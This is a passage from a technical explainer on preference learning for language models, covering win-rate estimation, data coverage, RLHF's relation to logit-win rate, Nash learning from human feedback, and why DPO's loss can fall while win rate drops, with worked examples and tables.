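which is a straight line in t. An estimator is unbiased if its average equals the true value for every possible t. That can happen only if h(t) is itself a straight line, h(t) = c + d·t. In that case it is easy to do, by setting g(0) = c and g(1) = c + d. Plain win rate is the case with c = 0 and d = 1, which is why evaluators can simply average the labels. Every other straight line that slopes upward ranks models in the same order as plain win rate.

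Pooling labels from many different pairs doesn't avoid this. If each pair has one independent label, the expected value of any estimator built from those labels is linear in each pair's preference probability when the others are held fixed.

Asking more people about the same pair helps with some choices of h. The product of two independent labels has an average of t², so two labels are enough to estimate the square without bias. In general, k labels on a pair give unbiased estimates only of polynomials in t of degree k or less. The logarithm and the logit aren't polynomials, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of either. Even with ten labels, estimating the logit from the observed win rate often fails. If t is 0.9, all ten labels favor the same winner about 35% of the time, and the logit of a 100% win rate is infinite.

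This isn't a failure of identification. With unlimited data, every pair that has a positive chance of appearing would eventually recur as often as the evaluator liked. In practice, though, evaluators have to learn from similar pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show how a judge model can do this with one label per pair. The judge reports a probability s and gets the reward 1 − (s − L)². Averaged over labels, the reward is

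```
1 − (s − t)² − t(1 − t)
```

which is highest when s equals t. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true preference probability, even though it never sees that probability for any pair. Li and colleagues prove that a judge with the highest possible average reward is correct on almost all pairs, provided that the judge is flexible enough to report the right number for each.

They also compared two ways to use 50,000 labels. For the open model Gemma-2-9B, a judge trained with this reward on one label for each of 50,000 pairs had a mean squared error of 0.076. A judge trained to imitate the average of ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs had an error of 0.097. The judges differed in training method as well as data, so the experiment doesn't show that spreading the labels out reduced the error. The labels also came from another language model playing randomly chosen personas.

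Even the better judge was not very accurate. Its mean squared error was 0.076, measured against the average of ten labels. Noise in those labels can account for at most 0.025 of that, which leaves a typical error of at least 0.22 in the preference probability.

Such errors do more damage when h is steep. If the true probability is 0.99 and the judge reports 0.95, plain win rate is off by 0.04 on that pair, but the logit is off by 1.65. Frauen and colleagues reduce this kind of error by using the label to correct the judge. For a single pair that always gets a label, their correction amounts to

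```
h(s) + h′(s) · (L − s)
```

where h′(s) is the slope of h at the judge's estimate. The average of this expression lies on the tangent to h at s. In the example, the correction brings the logit estimate from 2.94 up to about 3.79, while the true value is 4.60, so it removes about half the error. When h is a straight line, the tangent is h itself and the correction removes all of it.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples, the correction reduced the error in Bradley-Terry scores, which use the logit, from 0.62 to 0.25. The share of nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true scores rose from 9% to 90%. So evaluators can estimate nonlinear scores reasonably well, but they need a decent model of people's preferences. They don't need such a model to estimate plain win rate, because they can average fresh labels. This ease of measurement is probably the best reason to prefer plain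 win rate to other h-win rates, but it doesn't show that plain win rate is the right thing to measure.

### Coverage

Preference data identify a model's win rate against an anchor only if people have compared every possible pair of responses, one from each, except identical pairs, which count as 0.5 by convention.

In the running example, suppose nobody ever compared a with c. "Always a" faces a 10% of the time, b 50% and c 40%. The known comparisons contribute 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 to its win rate, and the missing comparison contributes between 0 and 0.4. Even unlimited data of this kind would therefore only narrow the win rate to between 0.5 and 0.9. The logit would have no bounds, because the missing term could be any number.

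The Bradley-Terry model derives the missing probability from the other two, which gives the earlier win rate of 0.872. Under this model, the data don't have to compare every pair of responses, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. But the missing probability then comes from the model's assumption, which the data can't test.

Some chains are much more informative than others. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset's comparisons constrain the score differences that matter on a test set, and call this connectivity. They trained simple scoring models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

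| Training data | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets emphasize safety, and both had low connectivity and low accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity but the second-highest accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its smaller differences in score between responses. With only four datasets, the result is suggestive at best.

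Coverage can also fail less visibly, when the people who give labels differ from those who don't. If users split evenly between two responses, but those who prefer the first are twice as likely to vote, the first will win two-thirds of the recorded votes, however many are collected. Frauen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for a given prompt, whether a pair gets a label doesn't depend on which response the person would choose. They note that their correction can't remove the bias if this assumption is false.

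When the data have coverage, win rate can be identified without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. An appendix to *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, from October 2026, reaches this conclusion for best-of-N systems, which return the highest-scoring of N responses. For these systems, win rate is identified as long as the preference probability is identified for the pairs of responses that the system and its opponent can produce.

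The appendix also shows how to reuse old comparisons. If both responses in each record came independently from the same model, and that model is also the opponent, one can estimate the new system's win rate by weighting each label:

```
weight = (chance that best-of-N returns y) / (chance that the original model gives y)
```

In the running example, let N be 2 and let the scoring rule rank a above b and b above c. The original model returns a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the system returns them with probabilities 0.19, 0.65 and 0.16. Dividing the system's probabilities by the original model's gives weights of 1.9, 1.3 and 0.4, and the weighted average of the labels approaches a win rate of 0.556.

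Coverage is guaranteed in this case because best-of-N returns only responses the original model could give, and no weight can exceed N. The method requires the two responses in each record to be independent. It wouldn't work on a dataset like the one for LLM-jp-4, whose developers picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a batch, unless one also knew how often each pair came up.

Guaranteed coverage can still be very thin. The best-of-N researchers tested their weights on 3,973 math word problems, using correct answers in place of preferences. With N at 256, the weighted data were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted problems, because the system mostly returned responses that the original model seldom gave. Fine-tuning has no limit like N on how far it can shift a model's responses, so a response that was so rare in the original data that nobody compared it with anything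 can become common.

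## In what sense does RLHF maximize win rate?

RLHF learns a score for each response and then trains the model to produce high-scoring ones, without computing a win rate at any stage. Whether this amounts to maximizing win rate depends on how the scores relate to preference probabilities and how the KL penalty changes the result.

### The two steps

In the first step, the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training maximizes the average over the records of

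```
log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )
```

where σ is the logistic function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the log of the probability of the recorded label. If Bradley-Terry holds and the network is flexible enough, then with unlimited data the fitted probabilities match the true ones on every pair that people compared.

In the second step, the developer trains the language model to maximize

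```
average reward − beta · KL
```

usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training program subtracts beta times log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)). PPO then makes answers with above-average totals more likely and the others less likely. No competing response appears anywhere in this step.

### From reward to win rate

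In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that average reward is nevertheless a form of win rate. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that y beats y′ are exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so logit P(y beats y′ | x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).
2. Averaging over the anchor's responses gives r(x, y) minus the anchor's average reward on that prompt.
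3. Averaging over prompts and the model's responses gives

```
logit-win rate = average reward of the model − average reward of the anchor
```

Training doesn't change the last term, so a model that maximizes average reward also maximizes logit-win rate, whatever the anchor, and the developer can leave the anchor out of training. This is specific to the logit. To maximize plain win rate, the developer would have to sample responses from the anchor during training, or train a network to estimate how well each response does against the anchor.

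Raising average reward always raises logit-win rate, but it can lower plain win rate. For example, one model from the previous section gives *a* 18% of the time and *c* otherwise. RLHF would favor it over a model that always gives *b*, even though always giving *b* has a slightly higher plain win rate.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that the logit's heavy weight on near-certain wins may be undesirable.

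### The target distribution

With a KL penalty, one can write down the best possible model exactly. Fix a prompt, and let g(y) be the average of h(P(y beats y′ | x)) over the anchor's responses. The objective is

```
Σ over y of  p(y) · [ g(y) − beta · log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) ]
```

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential factor and rescaling:

```
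p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( g(y) / beta ) / Z
```

where Z is the sum of the numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

```
beta · log Z − beta · KL(p, p*)
```

where KL(p, p*) is the same quantity as in the penalty, but measured from p* instead of the reference model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The best model is therefore p*, the reference model tilted toward responses with a high g. For RLHF, one can simply use r(y) in place of g(y), because the two differ by a constant that Z absorbs.

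In the running example, the exponentials of the rewards are 13.5, 1.5 and 1. With beta at 1, RLHF multiplies the reference probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 by these numbers, giving 1.35, 0.75 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives the target (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), which has a win rate of 0.686.

If h is the identity instead, the exponents are the average preference probabilities from the first section, 0.872, 0.500 and 0.407. The target is about (0.14, 0.50, 0.36), and its win rate is only 0.520, even though this objective, unlike RLHF's, contains plain win rate. The table compares these targets with others for different values of beta.

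| h | beta | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | KL from the reference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1 | 0.144 | 0.495 | 0.361 | 0.01 | 0.520 |
| logit (RLHF) | 1 | 0.540 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.61 | 0.686 |
| identity | 0.174 | 0.537 | 0.315 | 0.148 | 0.61 | 0.686 |
| identity | 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.104 | 0.033 | 1.61 | 0.818 |
| logit (RLHF) | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.30 | 0.872 |

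The gap at beta 1 comes almost entirely from a difference in scale. Preference probabilities differ by at most 1, while logits can differ by any amount, so the same beta restrains RLHF much less. When beta is lowered to 0.174 for the identity, the two targets are nearly the same and about equally far from the reference model. Comparing choices of h at equal beta is therefore misleading.

Tilting can't create a response that the reference model never gives, and it adds little probability to one that is extremely rare. Suppose the reference model gave response a once in a million times, and b and c in the same 5-to-4 ratio as before. At beta 1, RLHF's target would give response a only about 11 times in a million. Reaching the ceiling of 0.872 would then require a much smaller beta, which would make the model more vulnerable to errors in the reward.

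The logit also weakens the penalty when preferences look certain. If y always beats y′, the gap in reward is infinite, and the target gives y′ a probability of zero for any beta. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can easily happen by chance when data are limited. If y beats y′ with probability 0.8 and the dataset has three independent labels for the pair, all three favor y 51% of the time, and an exact fit would then treat the preference as certain.

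In practice, reward models don't fit the labels exactly, partly because developers regularize them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping RLHF close to the reference model. They propose using the identity for h. Because preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the tilt can then change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(1/beta), however one-sided the labels are.

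### Correspondence and consistency

Zhang and Ranganath judge training objectives by two properties. An objective has win-rate correspondence if any change to the model that improves the objective also improves h-win rate. It has win-rate consistency if the model that scores best on the objective also has the highest possible h-win rate. An objective that differs from h-win rate only by a constant has both properties. RLHF without the penalty is such an objective when h is the logit and Bradley-Terry holds.

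The KL penalty isn't a win rate, and once it is included, the RLHF objective no longer ranks models by either plain win rate or logit-win rate. With beta at 1, "always a" scores 0.30 on the objective (a reward of 2.60 minus a penalty of 2.30), the reference model scores 0.46, and RLHF's target scores 0.92. Moving from "always a" to the target therefore improves the objective, but plain win rate falls from 0.872 to 0.686 and logit-win rate falls from 2.14 to 1.06.

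Two weaker properties survive:

- **Regularized correspondence.** If the objective improves, then either h-win rate has gone up or KL has gone down. This follows because the objective is just h-win rate minus beta times KL.
- **Regularized consistency.** The best model has the highest h-win rate of any model whose KL is no larger than its own. A rival with a higher h-win rate and no more KL would have a better objective, which is impossible.

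The first property allows win rate to fall as long as the model moves back toward the reference model. But training usually starts at the reference model, where KL is zero and can't fall. Any model with a better objective than the starting model must therefore also have a higher h-win rate (for RLHF, the logit-win rate), even if win rate fell at some point during training.

The second property holds only for the h in the objective. RLHF's target has the highest logit-win rate possible at its KL, but not quite the highest plain win rate. In the table, the identity target at the same KL has a plain win rate about 0.0001 higher.

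Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give another example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. Suppose that a model must give the worst response exactly twice as often as the best one. The highest average reward, 0.73, then comes from giving the worst two-thirds of the time and the best one-third. A model that always gives the middle response averages only 0.69, but it beats the first model 50.5% of the time. They note that a strong KL penalty can have much the same effect as a fixed constraint like this one. The differences are small in both examples, so the choice between logit and identity probably matters less for this reason than for its effect on the strength of the penalty.

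### When Bradley-Terry is false

So far, the argument has assumed that reward differences reproduce the preference probabilities. If they can't, the first step of RLHF finds a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward model's training loss equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of the following quantity, averaged over compared pairs:

```
ω · log( ω / s ) + (1 − ω) · log( (1 − ω) / (1 − s) )
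```

Here ω is the true preference probability for the pair and s is the fitted one. The expression is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with these probabilities, and it is zero when they agree. The fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence, where each pair is weighted by how often it came up.

More data brings the reward model closer to this compromise, but not to the true preferences. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences among 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, without changing the closest Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near their target in both versions, but the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.066 for the altered preferences and 0.028 for the originals.

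The compromise has a simple meaning when both responses in each record come independently from the same source, as in many public datasets. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted probabilities then give every response the correct average win rate against that source, even if the probabilities for individual pairs are wrong. Under the fitted model, a higher reward always means a higher average win rate, so the response with the highest reward also has the highest plain win rate against the source. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result for the case where every pair is equally likely to come up. In that case, rewards rank the responses by their Borda scores.

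When Bradley-Terry is false, RLHF without a penalty therefore still maximizes plain win rate against the source of the data, but not logit-win rate against every anchor. In the previous section's example, the steady response beats each of two competitors with probability 0.75, while the uneven one beats them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.45. Suppose the source almost always produces one of these two competitors, each equally often, and people are evenly split between the two. The fitted rewards of the steady and uneven responses are then about 1.10 and 0.94 above those of the competitors. RLHF therefore favors the steady response, which has the higher plain win rate, although the uneven response's average logit is twice as high.

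This makes the result depend on how the data were collected. In the cycle from the previous section, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.9. If the source gives the three equally often, they all get the same reward, and changing the reference model would not increase the average reward. If the source instead gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the average win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. The fitted rewards are then about 0, −0.41 and 0.41, so RLHF without a penalty would learn to always answer C. These rewards imply that C beats B 70% of the time, but people prefer B to C 90% of the time. If the source had given B twice as often as each of the others, RLHF without a penalty would have learned to always answer A.

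Developers often collect new comparisons from a partly trained model and then continue training, so the responses in each round come from a different version of the model. If Bradley-Terry is false, this changes the rewards that best fit people's preferences, even when the preferences stay the same. Munos and colleagues conclude that the developer has to learn a new reward model each round.

### Nash learning from human feedback

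Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward and starts instead with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its prediction for each compared pair is correct no matter how often that pair appears in the data.

The second step looks for the model with the best worst-case win rate:

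```
maximize over p  the minimum over p′  of  win rate of p against p′
```

The two models' win rates always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. A model that solves it wins at least half the time against any competitor. In the cycle, the solution is to give A, B and C equally often, even if the collector samples A more. When one response beats all the others, as response a does in the running example, the solution is to always give it.

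The Nash solution also changes smoothly as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When one group makes up slightly less than a third of the population, RLHF without a penalty always gives one response. When that group grows to slightly more than a third, RLHF always gives another. Nash learning gives each response about a third of the time in both cases.

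As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the model near the reference model. Here it applies to both players, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. To find it, their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two operations:

```
opponent(y)   ∝  p_now(y)^(1 − η·beta) · p_ref(y)^(η·beta)
p_next(y)     ∝  opponent(y) · exp( η · average P(y beats y′) over the opponent's y′ )
```

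Here ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and η is the step size. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference model. The second line is the same kind of tilt as before, with h as the identity and the opponent as both anchor and starting point, so the anchor moves each time the model improves. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current model after T steps is at most 8 / (beta² · (T + 1)). The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, which isn't possible for a language model because its responses all depend on the same weights.

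Munos and colleagues also trained language models to summarize text against different opponents, and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge the summaries. A model trained against the fixed starting model beat it 94.3% of the time. A model trained against its own current version beat the starting model 98.3% of the time, and one trained against a blend of the two, with a weight of one-eighth on the starting model, beat it 98.2% of the time. The model trained against the blend was the strongest overall, beating the model with the fixed opponent 83.7% of the time and the self-trained model 59.2%.

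Training against the starting model wasn't the best way to beat it. One likely reason is that a weak opponent soon loses to almost any decent summary. Choosing an even better summary then adds little to win rate, and the KL penalty stops the model from moving further. Against a stronger opponent, the differences between good summaries still affect win rate. All the game-based methods used the same settings without individual tuning, so better tuning might narrow these gaps.

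### Games that are not constant-sum

Zhang and Ranganath treat Nash learning as one of a family of games in which two models each maximize their own h-win rate against the other. The two payoffs add up to 1 when h is the identity and to 0 when h is the logit. When h(t) = log t, the total varies. It is about −1.39 if each response wins half the time, but −2.41 if one wins 90% of the time. Both models can therefore gain by avoiding lopsided contests. Zhang and Ranganath include such games because "aligning to preferences is not inherently a constant sum endeavor".

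They don't work through a case where the choice matters, but one is easy to construct. Suppose response S loses to each of T, U and V by 49% to 51%, while T beats U, U beats V, and V beats T, each 99% of the time. Under plain win rate, the solution is an even mixture of T, U and V. If the payoff is log t and the opponent tries to minimize it, the solution is to always give S, because S never loses badly. If each side maximizes its own average log instead, there is an equilibrium in which both give S about 98% of the time.

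Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which payoffs lead to solutions that respect majority preferences, assuming no exact ties and an opponent who minimizes the first player's payoff. If one response beats every other by a majority, any strictly increasing h leads to a model that always gives that response. When there is no such response, they ask whether the solution stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. In the example, this group is T, U and V. For a continuous, strictly increasing h, they prove that the solution always stays within the Smith set exactly when

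```
h(t) + h(1 − t) = 2 · h(1/2)   for every t
```

This is the condition for the game to be constant-sum. With any other continuous, strictly increasing h, the solution leaves the Smith set for some preferences. With log t, the solution can be a response like S, which loses to every alternative in a majority vote. That's a serious objection to log t if majorities should decide. But T loses to V 99% of the time, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid answers that nearly everyone likes less than some available alternative could reasonably prefer S.

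## Why can DPO improve its loss while its win rate falls?

DPO has the same target distribution as RLHF, but its loss measures how well the model's probabilities predict the preference labels, not the model's win rate. The model can get better at predicting the labels while its responses get worse.

### From RLHF's target to the DPO loss

For a given prompt, RLHF's target multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/beta) and divides by a constant Z. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to express the reward in terms of the target:

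```
r(y) = beta · log( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + beta · log Z
```

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But under Bradley-Terry only differences in reward matter, so Z cancels:

```
P(y beats y′) = σ( beta · log( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) − beta · log( p*(y′) / p_ref(y′) ) )
```

In the running example with beta at 1, the target gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Dividing each by its reference probability gives 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The odds that a beats b are then 5.4/0.6 = 9, as they should be.

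DPO replaces p* in this formula with p, the model in training. The result is the model's implied preference probability. For each record, the loss is minus the log of the implied probability that the winner wins:

```
loss = −log σ( beta · log( p(winner) / p_ref(winner) ) − beta · log( p(loser) / p_ref(loser) ) )
```

When training starts, the model equals the reference model, so the implied probability that the winner beats the loser is 0.5 for every pair, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Training then widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser, each measured relative to the reference model. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can improve even if both responses become less likely.

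With unlimited data, DPO's average loss on a pair is lowest when the preference probability implied by the model equals the true one, as with RLHF's reward model. Under Bradley-Terry, RLHF's target matches the true probability on every pair, so no model has a lower loss. If a chain of comparisons connects all the responses that the reference model can give, no other model has a loss this low, because the comparisons fix the ratios between the responses' probabilities, which must add up to 1.

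The argument also assumes that the model can set the probability of each response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong without this assumption, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels. In its example, a model chooses among a good response with reward 1, the best response with reward 2 and a bad response with reward 0. The model has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of these responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, respectively. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

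Suppose nearly all the records compare the good response with the bad one, and the good response wins 73% of the time. With beta at 1, DPO matches this rate by raising θ to about 1, and the model then gives the good, best and bad responses with probabilities 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, but the win rate against the starting model also falls, from 0.50 to 0.47. RLHF would have lowered θ, because that increases the average reward. Real language models have far more parameters than this one, but still far fewer than there are possible responses, so how often each pair appears in the data can affect them too.

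### Stored pairs and new responses

Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO lacks win-rate correspondence even if the model is perfectly flexible, so its loss can improve while h-win rate falls. One reason is that the preference data contain a fixed set of response pairs, while the model's responses change during training.

In their example, people slightly prefer a to b and strongly prefer both to c. The reference model gives only a and b, and all the recorded responses come from it. To put numbers on this, suppose that a beats b 75% of the time, that both beat c at least 99% of the time, and that the reference model gives a 60% of the time and b 40%. With beta at 1, the loss is lowest for any model that gives a 4.5 times as often as b. Here are two such models:

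| Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Both models have the lowest possible loss, even though the second usually gives a response that almost everyone dislikes. RLHF would never produce the second model, because its KL penalty is infinite when a model can give a response that the reference model can't. DPO has no separate penalty, and its loss includes the reference model's probabilities only for the responses in the preference data.

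A real reference model would give c some tiny probability, but the DPO loss still wouldn't include c if it never appeared in the records. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which DPO made preferred responses less likely while widening their lead over the rejected ones. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

### Implied and true preferences

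Training on fresh pairs wouldn't be enough to make the DPO loss correspond to win rate. Win rate averages the true preference probabilities, while the DPO loss compares them with the probabilities the model implies, which are wrong until the model reaches the target.

Zhang and Ranganath demonstrate this with the running example and beta at 1. They use a fully online version of the loss, in which one response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from the anchor. This removes the problem of outdated pairs. They compare two models:

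| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of a, b and c | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 |
| DPO loss (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Logit-win rate | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| KL from the reference model | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The first model has the lower loss, but it has a lower win rate and is further from the reference model. So DPO's loss lacks even the correspondence with regularized win rate that RLHF's objective has. RLHF's objective ranks the models the other way, giving the first 0.72 and the second 0.77.

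The implied probabilities explain the difference:

| Pair | True probability | First model's implied probability | Second model's implied probability | First model's loss | Second model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.867 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| a over c | 0.931 | 0.879 | 0.996 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| b over c | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.972 | 1.22 | 1.44 |

The first model wrongly ranks c above b, while the second ranks them correctly but is much too confident that b will win. Because c wins 40% of these comparisons, the second model's overconfidence adds more to its loss than the wrong ranking adds to the first model's. But this overconfidence doesn't lower win rate. The second model has the higher win rate because it gives b, the better response, where the first mostly gives c.

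The two losses above use different mixes of pairs, since each model is compared on its own responses, but that difference doesn't cause the reversal. If the three pairs in the table count equally, the losses are 0.63 and 0.72, so the first model still has the lower loss.

Both models are far from the optimum, where the equally weighted loss would be 0.42. The objection is much weaker near the optimum, because two models' win rates against the same anchor can't differ by more than the square root of half the KL divergence between them. For example, a model with a KL of 0.02 from RLHF's target has a win rate within 0.1 of the target's. So the counterexample matters most for developers who stop training early or whose model can't get close to the target.

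### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Developers typically save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and then choose one. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing by each checkpoint's measured win rate instead of its validation loss, the loss on held-out records. They think the mismatch between loss and win rate may also explain why stopping DPO very early can help, even without signs of overfitting.

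Comparing runs by loss is even riskier when they use different values of beta. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.01, and again with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. The validation losses were almost identical, but one model's KL from the reference model was about three times the other's. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

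DPO's loss can improve while its win rate falls because the loss depends only on beta times the gap between the two log ratios. A gap of 100 with beta at 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 50 with beta at 0.02. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that distinguishes such runs. But for any fixed beta, the rescaled loss ranks models the same way as the standard loss, so it doesn't help with Zhang and Ranganath's counterexample.

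Kruzhilov also found that a smaller beta doesn't always move the model further from the reference model, even though the formula for the target suggests it should. In runs on another dataset, all with the same learning rate, lowering beta from 0.01 to 0.002 raised KL per token from 0.54 to 0.83, but with beta at 0.0005 the model hardly moved. The size of each update is proportional to beta, so training with a very small beta can stall long before the model reaches its target.

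Measuring win rate takes more work than reading the loss. Distinguishing two similar checkpoints can take hundreds of judgments, and the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate is probably ahead partly by chance, so its final evaluation should use new prompts. Scoring checkpoints with a reward model takes less work. If the reward model is accurate, this avoids the main defect of the DPO loss, because average reward tracks logit-win rate under Bradley-Terry.

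### Training on fresh pairs

Online DPO generates new pairs from the current model throughout training and has a person or an automatic judge label them. Semi-online DPO does the same, but only periodically updates the copy of the model that generates responses. Developers still use both stored and fresh pairs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two on benchmarks.

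In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated new pairs. For general instructions, they sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. For mathematics, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The offline version used only pairs from the starting model.

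| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4o judge | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |

The win rates are adjusted for length, and the mathematics scores come from separate training runs. Fresh pairs helped a great deal on AlpacaEval and somewhat less in mathematics. Updating the copy every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating it every step. *Humanline* (2025) found that sampling new responses every 32 steps worked best for following instructions, and that sampling at every step was slower and worse.

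More rounds of DPO don't always raise win rate. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports three rounds, each with new pairs. Average win rate rose from 40.9% after the first round to 54.4% after the third in one set of tests, but fell from 19.3% to 11.3% in another.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why fresh pairs can help so much. If the starting model rarely gives the responses that the target favors, most stored pairs contain little information about those responses. Each round of online training moves the model closer to the target, so the next round's pairs are more informative.

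They prove this under Bradley-Terry for a simplified class of models that includes the target. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the target's responses, let R bound how far the parameters have to move, and let ε be the error the developer will accept. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is

```
offline:  C / ε²
online:   the larger of  R² / ε²  and  C · log(R / ε)
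```

If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 1,000,000 comparisons offline and about 39,000 online.

Online DPO largely answers the objection about stored pairs. If the model starts giving a bad response often, that response will appear in new pairs and lose. Kim and colleagues' result also implies that their model's win rate approaches the target's, because its KL from the target shrinks. But this doesn't mean every drop in the loss raises win rate, and the two-model counterexample already used fresh pairs.

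The online loss isn't even lowest at RLHF's target. In the running example, moving from the target's probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 reduces the loss from 0.48 to 0.44. The second model predicts preferences less accurately, but it produces fewer pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, such as b against c. Online DPO's updates don't push the model toward easier pairs, because each update treats the sampled pairs as fixed. But a developer who sees the loss fall on fresh pairs can't tell whether the predictions have improved or the pairs have become easier.

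Lanchantin and colleagues note that lowering DPO's loss is not guaranteed to raise expected reward. For general instructions, they chose checkpoints by average reward on held-out prompts, adjusted for length because the reward model favored long responses. They also often saw training suddenly diverge. Their large gains therefore show that DPO works better with fresh pairs, but not that its loss reliably indicates performance.

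### How the choice of pairs moves the optimum

If Bradley-Terry holds and the model is flexible enough, changing which pairs people compare affects how fast DPO learns, but not its optimum. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that the optimum is unaffected only under Bradley-Terry. They assume that both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution, which gives every response a nonzero probability.

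The optimum can be the same for every source only if the true preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. If a source almost always gives one of two responses, the optimum has to match the true preference probability for that pair. An optimum that was the same for every source would therefore have to match the true probabilities of all pairs at once, and its log ratios would be Bradley-Terry scores for those preferences.

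In the earlier cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the source affects DPO much as it affected RLHF. These figures assume that beta is 1 and that the reference model gives each response a third of the time. If the source gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, DPO's optimum gives C about 48% of the time. If the source instead gives B half the time, the optimum gives A about 48% of the time.

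Identity preference optimization (IPO) depends on the source even when Bradley-Terry holds. This is the method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built on plain preference probabilities. It trains on stored pairs, like DPO, but with a squared loss:

```
loss = ( log( p(winner) / p_ref(winner) ) − log( p(loser) / p_ref(loser) ) − 1/(2 · beta) )²
```

IPO has the same optimum as plain win rate with a KL penalty, where the anchor is the source of the pairs. So whoever collects data for IPO also chooses an anchor, perhaps without realizing it.

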